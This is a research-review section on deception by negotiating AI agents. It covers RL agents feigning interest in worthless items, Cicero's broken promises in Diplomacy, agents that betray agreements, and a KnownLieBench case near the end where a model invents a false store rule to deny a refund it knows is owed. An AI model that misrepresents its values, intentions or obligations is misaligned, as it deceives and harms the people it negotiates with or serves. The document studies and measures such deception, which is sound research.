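### The 2026 league

ANAC held the first full edition of its current league for bargaining with people in 2026. ANAC's *Human-Agent Negotiation* describes agents that follow the alternating offers protocol but also exchange free text with a person, who can argue back. Free text gives both sides much more room to persuade and mislead than people had with the set phrases of 2017. The organizers announced winners on 20 August, again with separate prizes for good deals (individual advantage) and good impressions (subjective evaluation).

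Closerv22 topped the closing leaderboard from a trial tournament of 576 negotiations with a score of 5,948, followed by NegotiatorX with 5,844. The organizers' default agent came last with 2,500. ANAC cleared 19 entrants for the official competition, but not NegotiatorX, which had broken a naming rule. The leaderboard gives only each agent's total score and doesn't record whether the agents' messages were true.

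Neither prize necessarily discourages lying. LyingAgent's results suggest that a false claim, if the person believes it, could win the agent more points and still leave a good impression. The 2017 organizers could check people's stated preferences against their real ones. Applying the same check to agents' messages would show whether the best-scoring or best-liked entrants misstate what they want. ANAC plans another edition in Kyoto in August 2027 but has not yet announced its rules.

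## Dialogue agents trained by reinforcement learning

Zahra Nazari programmed LyingAgent's fixed-pie lie herself. In 2017, the year LyingAgent won its league, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, based mostly at Facebook, reported in *Deal or No Deal?* that their agents had started to feign interest in worthless items without anyone programming the tactic. They wrote that the agents had "learnt to deceive" simply by trying to achieve their goals. Later studies have repeated the claim, although the evidence for it is weaker than the phrase suggests.

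### Books, hats and balls

In the group's task, two players divide a set of five to seven books, hats and balls that both can see. Each player has private values that add up to 10 points for the whole set. Every kind of item is worth something to at least one player, and some are worth something to both, so the two players can't both score 10. They chat in ordinary English, and then each separately records the division they think they agreed on. If the records conflict, both score nothing. They also score nothing if they give up, which they may do after ten turns.

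Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 dialogues between people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The dialogues averaged 6.6 short messages, and 80% ended in agreement. Players scored an average of 6.0.

Workers earned 15 cents per dialogue, plus a 5-cent bonus for a maximum score. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) found in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* that this kind of payment encourages workers to finish as fast as possible, because they earn more by playing more games than by playing well. Workers in a hurry have little reason to bluff, so the dialogues may show people being more honest than usual.

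### Imitation, then reward

Lewis and colleagues began with imitation training, using a recurrent neural network, which reads text word by word and carries forward a summary of what came before. It learned to predict each word of a dialogue from the items, one player's values and the words so far. The resulting agent wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. Lewis's slides for a talk on the work, *Deal of No Deal?*, illustrate this with a partner who says "I'll take everything" and an agent that replies "Sounds good to me!"

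In the next step, reinforcement learning, two copies of the imitation model negotiated with each other, but only one of them learned. After each dialogue, the training procedure compared the learner's score with a running average of earlier scores. A score above the average made the words the learner had used more likely in future, and a score below it made them less likely. The final word had the most weight, which fell by 5% for each word further from the end. If the average was 6 and a dialogue earned 10, the final word would get a weight of 4 and a word forty places earlier about 0.5. The scheme therefore gave a deceptive opening move much less credit than a stubborn demand at the end.

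The researchers froze one copy because the agents drifted away from English when both learned. In one such dialogue from Lewis's slides, one agent keeps repeating "to me to me to me" while the other replies with fragments such as "i i everything else". To keep its language recognizable, the researchers also gave the learning copy one imitation update on the human dialogues after every four reinforcement updates. The training used 4,086 simulated conversations.

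### Rollouts

The group also changed how a trained model chooses its replies. At each turn, the agent drafts ten possible replies. For each one, it simulates five continuations of the conversation, called rollouts, predicting what both players would say until the final deal. It then sends the reply with the highest average score. A rollout counts for less when the model's prediction of the deal the players would record is less certain, since players earn nothing if their records conflict.

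Suppose an agent values two hats at 5 points each and everything else at zero. It drafts an honest request for the hats and a greedy request for almost everything. In the simulations, the agent gets both hats three times and one hat twice with the honest request, an average of 8 points. With the greedy request, it gets both hats four times and one hat once, an average of 9, so it sends the greedy request.

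Lewis and colleagues explain deception by the gap between how likely a line was and how much reward it could earn. The people in their data were generally honest, so the imitation model assigned a low probability to deceptive lines, but such a line could still earn a high reward. If the model would say a line 5% of the time, that line appears at least once among ten independent drafts 40% of the time (1 − 0.95^10). If the rollouts always rate it best, the agent will use it eight times as often as the imitation model would.

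This procedure does not check whether a line is true. Lewis and colleagues describe deceit as a complex skill that involves hypothesising about another's beliefs and that children learn relatively late. But their agent, which predicts words and scores, could find a line that creates a useful false impression without separately estimating its partner's beliefs.

### The published dialogue

In the group's published example of deception, an agent with both reinforcement learning and rollouts bargained with a person over four books, two hats and a ball. The agent valued the hats at 5 points each and everything else at 0. The person valued the books at 1 point each, and the hats and ball at 2 points each.

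The agent first offered the person the ball in return for everything else. The person refused, saying the ball would not give them anything. The agent then said it needed the hats and the person could have the rest, and the person accepted. The agent scored 10 out of 10 and the person scored 6. The second offer gave the person four more books than the first, and the agent gave up nothing it valued.

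This fits the definition of feigned interest, but it could also be an ordinary extreme opening. The person misstated a value too, since the ball was worth 2 points to them.

The feint may not have been necessary either. In another dialogue from the same study, the same kind of agent valued a book and a hat but not three balls. It offered the balls straight away, repeated its demand when the person refused, and also ended with 10 points to the person's 6. In the first dialogue, though, the person might have responded to an honest opening by holding out for one of the hats, which would have left the agent with 5 points and the person with 8. A single transcript can't show whether the person would have done so.

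A second example in Lewis's slides, labelled "apparently deliberately deceptive", looks a little clearer. The agent seems to value only the ball, but asks for the ball and two hats. When the other player asks for three hats, the agent settles for the ball and one hat. Here the agent did not ask for almost everything, so greed is a less likely explanation for why it asked for the hats.

### A claim without a count

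Lewis and colleagues mention "numerous cases" of feigned interest but give no rate. They also don't compare the trained agent with the imitation model or with people on this behaviour, so it is hard to tell whether the reward caused it.

The human dialogues contained at least some bluffing. In one that Lewis shows in the slides, a player calls an allocation of four books a "final offer" and later accepts a different deal. *Emergent Deception from Semi-Cooperative Negotiations*, a 2023 hackathon report by Elias, Liu and Wang, describes the dataset as containing many deceptive examples, which contradicts the original account that players were generally honest. Neither group supports its description with a count. If people often asked for items that were worthless to them, the agent could have learned to do the same by imitation.

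Researchers could still use the group's released code and data to count how often people, the imitation model and the reward-trained agents ask for an item worth nothing to them and later give it up. If the rate is much higher with reward than without it, the reward is probably responsible. As in Shkolnikov's check for errors in both directions, they should also count how often the agents give away items they value.

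Lewis and colleagues also found that the fully trained agent often began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counteroffer. They suggest that in the human dialogues, messages that opened this way usually came near the end, and partners rarely kept negotiating afterwards. The agent's simulations would therefore predict that these words help an offer succeed. Real people found the habit frustrating. Lewis and colleagues class it as a linguistic error, but a false signal of acceptance is also misrepresentation under this report's definition, at least until the partner reads the rest of the message.

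### Better scores against a copy than against people

The researchers tested four versions of the agent on new scenarios, against the frozen imitation model and against people. They told the people that their partners were human, and few seemed to realize they were negotiating with a machine. Each pair of scores in the table lists the agent's average first and its partner's second, with failed negotiations counted as zero.

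| Version | Against the frozen model | Against people | Agreement with people | Agent's score in deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% | 6.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% | 6.4 |
| Rollouts | 7.3 to 5.1 | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% | 7.1 |
| Both | 8.3 to 4.2 | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% | 8.0 |

The full agent scored almost twice as much as the frozen model but did slightly worse against people than the imitation agent. It reached better deals but fewer of them, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. People also did worse, averaging 4.2 points with the full agent and 5.8 with the imitation agent. Many walked away with nothing rather than give in to an agent that kept rephrasing the same demand.

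Whatever feigned interest the full agent learned didn't raise its average score with people. But the agent also became more stubborn, so the scores don't show the effect of the feigned interest alone.

Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, trace the learner's stubbornness to its training partner, a frozen model that imitates human dialogues. About 80% of those dialogues end in a deal, so the partner tends to accept almost anything. In one simulated dialogue, the only hat is worth 7 points to the partner and the books are worth nothing, yet it accepts two books and lets the learner take the hat. An agent that trains against such a partner has little need to lie, because repeating a demand works.

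### Binding offers and cheap talk

Lewis and colleagues rewarded agents only for their own points. *Emergent communication through negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) varied the reward and gave the agents no human language to start from. Two agents, each with its own hidden values for the items, divided peppers, cherries and strawberries. A selfish agent was rewarded only for its own gain, and a prosocial agent for the sum of both agents' gains.

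The agents could have two channels. On the proposal channel, they exchanged explicit divisions, and accepting the other agent's latest proposal made it binding. On the linguistic channel, they exchanged non-binding strings of symbols with no fixed meaning. When only the linguistic channel was open, each agent still chose a proposal at every turn, but the other had to decide whether to accept it without seeing it. An agent could therefore send a message that didn't match its proposal.

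The researchers varied the number of turns at random between 4 and 10. If the agents had known which turn was last, the one due to make the final offer could have waited and then demanded nearly everything.

Each pair trained on its own, using only its reward. The table shows how much of the highest possible joint gain the pairs achieved.

| Agents | Proposals only | Symbols only | Both channels | Neither |
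|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 87% | 75% | 87% | 77% |
| Prosocial | 93% | 99% | 92% | 95% |

Pairs of selfish agents learned to use binding proposals, starting with ambitious demands and compromising over several turns. But they didn't learn to use cheap talk. Their messages mostly repeated a single symbol, each agent tried to take everything, and they did no better than pairs with no channel.

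Prosocial pairs did best with cheap talk. The second agent learned to describe its values, and the first compared them with its own and proposed a suitable division. Cao and colleagues trained a separate program to recover the hidden values from the messages. The program was right 81% of the time for the second agent in prosocial pairs, but at most 25% of the time for selfish agents, barely better than the 20% it achieved without the messages.

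The selfish agents' empty messages resemble the babbling equilibrium in cheap-talk theory. A message that nobody acts on can't deceive anyone, so these messages aren't evidence that selfish agents are honest. In the 2017 experiment, by contrast, the agents' partners had learned English from people who usually meant what they wrote, so they responded to a request for books as if it came from someone who wanted books. Imitation training may therefore have made deception possible by leading partners to trust what they were told, even if the reward gave the agents a reason to deceive.

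Agents can still feign interest when proposals are binding, as in the tournaments, but apparent feints need careful reading. In one transcript from Cao and colleagues, the first agent demands three peppers, four cherries and four strawberries, then drops the strawberries, which are worth only 1 point each to it. The demand was more likely an error than a feint, because the pool contained only one strawberry and both agents would have scored nothing if the other had accepted.

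A prosocial reward also makes an agent easy to exploit. In another experiment, Cao and colleagues placed one agent in a community of ten with different rewards and measured how a selfish newcomer did against the prosocial members. With only one prosocial member and only the proposal channel, a selfish agent that moved first obtained 81% of its maximum possible gain, or 96% if it could also recognize its partner by a name tag. It didn't need to lie, because a prosocial partner loses no reward by giving an item to someone who values it at least as much.

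### When interests partly conflict

Fully selfish and fully prosocial rewards leave out most of the range between conflict and cooperation. In *Emergent Communication under Competition*, Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021) studied that range with a game in which a sender knows something the receiver must act on, much like the shop's agent and the freezer customer. They varied how far apart the two sides' interests were and trained both with standard reinforcement learning. The agents communicated less as the conflict grew, but they still communicated when their interests were only partly opposed. Cao and colleagues had suggested that language needs cooperation to emerge, and this result means partial cooperation can be enough.

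Noukhovitch and colleagues also separate communication from manipulation. A message can change the receiver's behaviour without benefiting it, so a study that measured only this influence would count a successful lie as good communication. Comparing the receiver's score with what it would have earned without the message avoids this mistake.

The group then returned to the negotiation over peppers, cherries and strawberries, in which selfish agents had not learned to use cheap talk. Communication emerged only if both sides benefited from it. After the researchers changed the rule for ending the negotiation, selfish agents did learn to communicate. Their failure to do so in 2018 therefore depended on the rules of the game as well as on selfish reward. Deception may also depend on the rules, so an experiment that finds none under one set of rules doesn't rule it out under another.

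### Fairer rewards and tougher partners

Chawla and colleagues rebuilt the 2017 training setup but changed the reward and the practice partner. Their fair reward is the agent's own points minus 0.75 times the difference between the two scores, whichever side is ahead. The hats dialogue shows how the fair reward compares with the selfish and prosocial rewards.

| Deal | Agent's points | Person's points | Selfish reward | Fair reward | Prosocial reward |
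|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes all but the ball | 10 | 2 | 10 | 4 | 12 |
| Agent takes both hats | 10 | 6 | 10 | 7 | 16 |
| One hat each, person takes the rest | 5 | 8 | 5 | 2.75 | 13 |

The fair and prosocial rewards both give the agent a reason to let the person have the books. But under all three rewards, the agent does better with both hats than with one. So if pretending to want the books stops the person from holding out for a hat, even a prosocial agent gains from pretending. A prosocial reward removes the gain from a lie that only moves points from one side to the other, as Anna's lie about fruit did, but not from a lie that steers a selfish partner towards a larger total.

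The researchers trained six agents and had each bargain with about 100 people. The averages below count failed negotiations as zero.

| Reward | Practice partner | Agent's points | Person's points | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Imitation model | 5.58 | 4.70 | 19.8% |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 5.20 | 4.59 | 24.4% |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 5.90 | 6.18 | 9.7% |
| Fair | Imitation model | 5.99 | 5.72 | 5.2% |
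| Fair | Fair agent | 6.04 | 5.87 | 6.0% |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.80 | 5.59 | 5.2% |

The agents' own scores did not differ significantly, so the selfish reward gave the selfish agents no clear advantage with people. The selfish agent that practised against another selfish agent learned to make concessions, because its partner would otherwise have let the talks fail. People scored more points against it than against any other agent, but they generally liked the fair agents better and were more satisfied with the outcomes of negotiating with them.

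Chawla and colleagues measured points, failed talks and satisfaction, but not deception. Their results suggest that a developer can make an agent less aggressive by changing its training partners, without changing its selfish reward. It is less clear whether this would also reduce feigned interest. A tough partner punishes stubbornness by refusing to agree, but none of these partners could learn an agent's true values and punish it for misrepresenting them.

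### Controlling what reward can change

In the 2017 agent, the same parameters determined both what to demand and how to phrase it. Two later designs separated these decisions, which limits how reward can produce a misleading message.

In *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, Yarats and Lewis (2017) had their model choose a plan for each message before putting it into words. The model learned 50 kinds of plan for each set of items, grouping messages by their effect on the rest of the conversation rather than by their wording. Reinforcement learning could adjust only the choice of plan, so the model's English did not degrade.

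Yarats and Lewis also used these plans in rollouts. The original ten drafts were often paraphrases of one another, whereas the new method compared drafts with different purposes. This should help an agent find good proposals, but presumably also makes the options more likely to include a useful feint.

*Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reduced each message to a simple move. In the task of dividing books, hats and balls, the system recognized greeting, agreeing, disagreeing, insisting, asking a question and proposing a division. Reinforcement learning chose among these moves, with separate versions rewarded for their own points, for equal outcomes or for long conversations. The system had no move for stating what an item is worth, so the reward could not directly teach an agent to state a false value. It could still teach the agent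 to propose taking a worthless item. A researcher could find such proposals easily because the system records each one explicitly.

The system retrieved and adapted its wording from human messages, so it could deceive by imitating them. He and colleagues also collected 6,682 dialogues about second-hand goods, in which they encouraged the workers to embellish. In one, a buyer pleads for a lower price because their mother is very sick. A system that reuses such a sentence makes a false claim to its partner, even if its reward had nothing to do with that claim.

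### Counting false messages

Liao and colleagues counted false messages in a modified version of the 2017 task. They used OpenAI's general language model GPT-3.5 and gave it instructions but, in most experiments, no example dialogues. In each of up to ten rounds, two copies of the model played 500 games, and the researchers then trained the model to reproduce the dialogues with above-average rewards. Like reinforcement learning, this form of imitation makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

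They set the reward as

reward = own points + λ × partner's points,

where λ is 0 for a selfish agent, 1 for a prosocial one and −1 for strict competition. Another model, GPT-4, then marked messages and final proposals that misstated an item's value, claimed more items than existed or contradicted what the players had agreed. Its judgements matched the researchers' own on 92 of 100 messages.

| Reward | False or inconsistent before training | After training |
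|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 27% | 6% |
| Prosocial | 24% | 4% |

Liao and colleagues contrast this fall with an increase in lying in the 2017 study. But Lewis and colleagues never measured an increase, so Liao and colleagues are comparing a count with a set of examples.

The fall also reflects a change in competence more than in honesty. Before training, the model reached a valid agreement with its copy in only 6.8% of games, and it often invented items or forgot its own values. Games with such errors usually earned nothing, so the selection removed them. The percentage of marked messages fell by about the same amount under both rewards, as one would expect if most of these messages were mistakes and not attempts to profit. And the count leaves out feigned interest, because a request for a worthless hat doesn't misstate its value, exceed the supply or break an agreement.

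Prosocial agents were more open, however. They wrote increasingly long messages and often shared their exact values, while selfish agents' dialogues became shorter. Selfish agents may have learned from their reward to withhold information rather than to lie. Liao and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that long arguments tended to go off track and end without a deal, so the selection removed those too.

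Strict competition led the model to submit the items its partner should receive, instead of its own, after the discussion. Two copies that both did this still submitted compatible divisions, but about 95% of games failed in preliminary tests with people. To a human partner, the model would seem to have broken the agreement, although it gained nothing by doing so. Liao and colleagues attribute the behaviour to the small number of successful games available for training.

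Elias and colleagues looked for feigned interest in GPT-4 on the original task. They found examples in which the model pretended to want worthless items although the prompt had not suggested it, which they call weak evidence. Neither they nor the 2017 study report how often this happened. When the prompt encouraged GPT-4 to misrepresent its values, an agent that moved first obtained 71% of the available points, compared with 65% otherwise, and an agent that moved second obtained 48%, compared with 45%. Misrepresentation can therefore raise an agent's score in this task, but the experiment doesn't show how often a model would choose it unprompted.

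Researchers still use the task with newer models. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) includes it among its tests of deception (see "Training agents to bargain honestly"), while Miceli-Barone and colleagues instead use price negotiations to measure honesty after training for profit (see "Language models optimised for profit"). Anyone counting feigned interest in newer agents would also have to consider the agents' instructions. *IB-RL* (2026), for example, prompts its agent to open with a favorable offer and to "concede low-value items strategically". An agent that follows this advice may ask for a ball it doesn't value and then give it up, but the tactic would be hard to call emergent because the prompt encourages it.

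## Promises and betrayal in Diplomacy

The agents described so far mostly misled others about what they valued or would accept. In the board game Diplomacy, all players know that the others want territory, but not what they will do next. The game therefore tests whether players misrepresent their intentions, such as by making promises they will not keep.

Seven players control Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey on the eve of the First World War. They compete for 34 supply centers, and a player who holds 18 wins outright. Each turn, the players talk privately in pairs and then submit their moves at the same time. A unit can't dislodge another of equal strength by itself, so players need others to support their attacks. The rules don't enforce promises, so England can promise to support a German fleet into Sweden and then order its own fleet somewhere else.

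Betraying an ally can raise a player's score considerably. Under one scoring system, a player's share of the points is proportional to the square of the number of supply centers it holds. If five surviving players hold 12, 10, 6, 4 and 2 centers, the leader gets 48% of the points. Taking two centers from the player with 10 would raise the leader's share to 62%.

### How Cicero wrote its messages

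Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, presented Cicero, an agent that Meta, Facebook's parent company, built to play the game in English. Meta describes how it produces a message in four steps:

1. Cicero predicts every player's moves from the board and its own conversations.
2. A planning algorithm refines this prediction and chooses moves for Cicero and for the player it is writing to. The team calls this pair of moves the intent.
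3. A language model drafts several messages that fit the intent.
4. Filters discard poor drafts.

The planner assumes that each player tries to score well but stays fairly close to what people usually do after a similar conversation. It chooses one set of moves for Cicero, so that messages to different players are based on the same plan. For the recipient of a message, it picks the plausible move that helps Cicero most. A typical message therefore asks for that move and describes Cicero's current plan.

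The language model learned from nearly 13 million messages in 40,408 online games between people, who sometimes lied. Bakhtin and colleagues trained a second model to infer which moves a conversation suggested, because pairing each message with the moves its sender then made would have taught the language model that players who are about to attack send friendly messages. They estimated how likely a player was to open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn", and removed the 5% of turns with the highest estimates from the second model's training data.

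The lies stayed in the language model's training data, but a false promise of support now usually appeared next to the promised move instead of the betrayal that followed. The model so learned to promise support when the intent included support. During a game, the planner supplied Cicero's real plan as the intent, so the message should have been true. Experts checked unfiltered messages in 126 situations and found that 93% fitted the plan, compared with 83% from a version that didn't receive intents.

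One filter looked for drafts that contradicted the intent, and caught 65% of them in a small test. Another estimated how eight drafts would affect the recipient's moves and, if the difference was large enough, discarded the three that were worst for Cicero. It was meant to keep Cicero from revealing its plans to the players it was about to attack. Because this filter scores messages by their effect rather than their truth, it favors silence or vagueness before an attack. Noam Brown, one of the developers, acknowledged in Screenshot's *Meta's new AI can deceive and beat humans* that Cicero would "strategically leave out information", although the team filtered out the most extreme deception.

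The developers had a competitive reason to prefer honesty. According to Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*, strong players lie less than casual ones because lasting alliances allow more complex plans. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player on the team, also gives a strategic reason for tying messages to plans.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, against 82 people who had not been told that one of their opponents was a machine. It averaged 25.8% of the points, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that Cicero had reached this level while being "largely honest and helpful" to the people it spoke to.

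### The dispute

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) read the published transcripts and, in *AI Deception*, called Cicero "an expert liar". Their main example, which they call premeditated deception, comes from a game in which Cicero played France. It first discussed an invasion of the North Sea with Germany, then promised England support there. Once England believed the promise, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack.

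In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to keep troops out of an area between them, but soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another game, it played Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the person playing Russia asked why, Cicero said it had expected Russia to attack first. Park and colleagues also report that when a player asked Cicero where it had been during a ten-minute technical failure, it said it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

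The developers had already answered such charges when they released Cicero. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes Mike Lewis, who had also led the 2017 study of books, hats and balls, as saying that "all its messages correspond to actions it currently plans to take", but that its plans sometimes change. Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy expert on the team, wrote on Reddit under the account MetaAI_Official that Cicero only ever "lied" by accident.

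Park and colleagues reject this explanation for the North Sea case because Cicero promised England its support only after planning the attack with Germany. *We need to talk about Cicero*, a later commentary, shows that the explanation is technically possible. Cicero may not have had a settled plan when it opened by asking Germany which of them should advance. It could then have planned to support England when it promised to, and changed its plan again before it next wrote to Germany. Even its remark to Germany that England was expecting its support could refer to a plan it had since dropped. The commentary still calls this reading absurd. It argues for judging Cicero by whether its messages and moves together look strategically deceptive and harm another player, regardless of the plan behind each message.

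### How an honest message becomes false

Cicero recomputed its plan every time it sent or received a message, and played its latest plan when the turn ended. It could therefore send a promise that matched its plan, then change the plan a minute later. Cicero had no rule requiring it to keep the promise or tell the other player about the change.

Under this design, making a promise could even contribute to Cicero breaking it, without any part of the system planning a lie. The planner used Cicero's conversation with England, including Cicero's own promises, to predict England's moves. If Cicero promised support, the planner would tend to predict that England would rely on it and perhaps leave a territory undefended, which would make attacking that territory look more advantageous.

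The planner did give some weight to acting consistently with the conversation. It chose the moves with the highest value of

expected score + 0.003 × log(probability that a person would make these moves after this conversation).

If people would choose betrayal 100 times less often than keeping the promise, the penalty for betrayal is 0.003 × log(100), or about 0.014 points. The average player scores 0.143, so Cicero would betray if doing so raised its expected score by more than about a tenth of that average.

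Cicero's promises about later turns were even less connected to its plans. Its planner chose moves only for the current turn, and a model that imitated people filled in the moves after that. A long-term non-aggression agreement could therefore sound human without reflecting any plan. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero didn't model how its messages would affect its relationships over the rest of the game, so little in its design would lead it to protect its reputation.

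Cicero's intents contain only moves, so they don't explain why it excused an absence by mentioning a girlfriend. The developers knew that the language model invented details of a personal life, and they blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce this. Park and colleagues suggest that the excuse may have helped Cicero pass as human. But a model that imitates people who explain their absences would produce the same excuse whether or not it helped.

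The transcripts alone can't show whether the promise to England matched Cicero's plan at the time or contradicted it and slipped through the filters. Either way, England believed something false about Cicero's intentions because of what Cicero had said, which makes this misrepresentation by the definition used here. It was also emergent, since the developers had tried to prevent it and had rewarded Cicero only for its results in the game. Calling it "premeditated" is harder to justify, because that requires a plan to deceive that lasted from one message to the next.

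### Counting broken commitments

Park and colleagues chose striking cases, which don't show how often Cicero misled people or whether it did so more than its opponents. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the other seats. This time the human players knew they were facing a machine. They entered their planned moves before the talks and marked every message they sent or received as true or false.

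The researchers trained a program to extract promised moves from the messages and compare them with the moves the players then made. The table shows broken commitments as a share of all messages.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% |
| Cicero to another Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
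| Person to another person | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

People broke their word more often than Cicero did. However, only about half of the broken commitments that the program flagged were real, and it missed 29% of those in a checked sample. It also considered only specific moves, so it could not detect a false offer of alliance. An unannounced change of plan counted as a broken commitment. This measure suits the dispute about Cicero because it doesn't depend on what the agent intended.

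People nevertheless suspected Cicero more, marking 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. They were poor at detecting lies, and correctly identified only five in the messages between people.

People also admitted to 273 deliberate lies to Cicero and 45 to one another. Wongkamjan and colleagues report these as 3.7% and 0.6% of all messages people sent, but people wrote to Cicero more than twice as often as to each other. Admitted lies made up about 5.3% of people's messages to Cicero and 2.0% of their messages to each other, a smaller but still clear difference. According to USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), people lied to Cicero more once they recognized it as an AI.

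Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but its messages probably contributed little. People persuaded other people to make a suggested move 21.1% of the time, while Cicero persuaded people only 10.9% of the time. In a further 180 games between copies of Cicero, some copies could send messages and others couldn't. The most useful form of communication gained an agent an estimated 0.2 supply centers, compared with 2.8 for playing France instead of Russia. These results cast doubt on Park and colleagues' claim that repeated deception helped Cicero to an overwhelming victory in the North Sea game, which it may have won through better tactics anyway.

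### Agents that punish broken agreements

*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles et al., 2022), published the same year as Cicero, studied broken promises in a setting where programs could detect every one. The researchers, mostly at DeepMind, replaced English with formal agreements about the next turn. They started with agents that had learned to play without communication, first by imitating people and then through reinforcement learning. They kept these agents' playing skills fixed and added different rules for making and keeping agreements.

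The agents could make two kinds of agreement. Two agents could make peace, promising not to attack each other's units or supply centers, or they could agree on exactly which moves each would make. To find good agreements, the agents simulated the next turn under each possible deal. For exact moves, they looked for deals where the product of both sides' gains was high, as in the Nash rule from the fruit example.

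At first, the agreements were binding. Agents that agreed on exact moves won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that couldn't negotiate, and agents that made peace agreements won up to 56% more often. The researchers then let some agents break their word. A "simple deviator" accepted agreements and ignored them when choosing its moves. A "conditional deviator" predicted what its partner would do if the partner kept the agreement, then chose its best reply. Conditional deviators won two to three times as often as agents that kept every agreement. Cicero's planner made a similar calculation when it relied on a player's trust, but it applied a small penalty to moves that were inconsistent with the conversation.

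Kramár and colleagues tried two defences. Some agents simply stopped making agreements with anyone who had broken one. This reduced the deviators' advantage but didn't always remove it. Other agents, called sanctioning agents, punished the offender for the rest of the game by choosing moves with the highest value of

own chance of winning − deviator's chance of winning.

Suppose one move gives a sanctioning agent a 20% chance of winning and the deviator 25%, while another gives them 18% and 15%. The sanctioning agent punishes the deviator by picking the second move, which lowers its own chance by 2 percentage points and the deviator's by 10. Deviators won much less often than sanctioning agents when the sanctioning agents outnumbered them.

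The researchers built a "learned deviator" that kept its agreements until the immediate gain from breaking one was large enough and the other players were too weak to retaliate effectively. They tuned both thresholds to maximize its win rate against six sanctioning agents.

| Learned deviator's behaviour | Peace agreements | Agreements on exact moves |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
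| Average turn of first betrayal | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a betrayal | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Games won after a betrayal | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Advantage over sanctioning agents in win rate | 1.7% | 1.0% |

Punishment therefore removed nearly all of the gain from breaking agreements. The learned deviator still broke its word when it expected to get away with it, and it won more than half of the games in which it did so, whereas each of seven equal players would win about one in seven. Its win rate was high partly because it waited for a strong position before breaking an agreement. So a low average rate of broken promises, like the one Wongkamjan and colleagues found for Cicero, can coexist with betrayals at decisive moments.

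These betrayals are only partly emergent. The researchers programmed the ability to break agreements, and the tuning determined when to use it.

Punishing others also puts the punishing agent at a disadvantage, more so when many agents break agreements. A sanctioning agent that kept learning might stop punishing, or start breaking agreements itself. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioning agents was only close to an equilibrium, and suggested that repeated games against the same opponents or a reputation system might keep agents cooperating.

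This defence relies on the public moves that follow each promise. In a price negotiation, a seller who falsely claims a limit of $1.70 for the rice may never be found out, so the buyer has nothing to punish. Rules that make lying useless don't require evidence of a lie (see "Bargaining rules designed to make lying useless"). Developers can sometimes penalize deception during training because they know the agent's real limit (see "Training agents to bargain honestly").

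### Language models without special training

Cicero needed a large collection of human games and a purpose-built planner. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) presents software that lets any language model play the full game, including the private talks. The paper cites evidence from Wongkamjan and colleagues that Cicero won mainly through strategy, and suggests that special training in communication may matter less than researchers had thought.

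Comparing the honesty of such models with Cicero's would require counting broken promises in the same way. Wongkamjan and colleagues counted them as a share of all messages, but about half the messages in the human games they used to train their program contained no information about moves. Excluding such messages would roughly double the rates for both Cicero and people, to between 1% and 3%.

A language model may also break a promise without a strategic reason. Cicero had a planner to find strong moves, but a general language model has to read the board from a text description and write its own orders. It may promise support and then order the wrong unit, or forget an agreement from an earlier turn. According to *Democratizing Diplomacy*, the older model GPT-4 sometimes did worse than random play in GameBench, a 2024 test of strategic reasoning in games. Shkolnikov's check for errors in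 both directions could help separate such blunders from betrayal by comparing how often a model gains supply centers by breaking promises with how often it loses them that way.

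## Language models told only to get a good deal

Unlike Cicero, the language models discussed here had no special training in bargaining. They received a role, some private information and a goal, and in most of the tests nobody told them to mislead. (Two studies that trained models for profit also tested them untrained; see "Language models optimised for profit".)

### Denying a refund that the company owes

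KnownLieBench, the benchmark from *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, checks what the model knew better than the other tests do, although it doesn't involve haggling over a price. Each of 18 models worked as a customer-service agent for a company that would save money by turning customers down. The cases come from eight areas, including retail refunds, rental deposits, health insurance and vehicle recalls, and in each case a law or a published store policy settles what the company owes. The model first had to correctly answer a neutral question about what the customer was owed. It then chatted with a customer, played by GPT-4o-mini, who could look up the policy.

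In the refund cases, a private note told the agent that cash refunds would count against its performance record. The note instructed the agent to avoid paying one "by any means available to you in the conversation" and to keep the money in the company. It didn't mention lying, whereas the prompt that ordered agents to lie also gave them sample replies with plausible false reasons.

One customer wanted a refund because a charging station had arrived without its power adapter. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had only the private note about refunds. It wrote in its reasoning that it needed to "issue a refund without giving in to their request", then invented a rule that gave store credit to customers who were closing their accounts.

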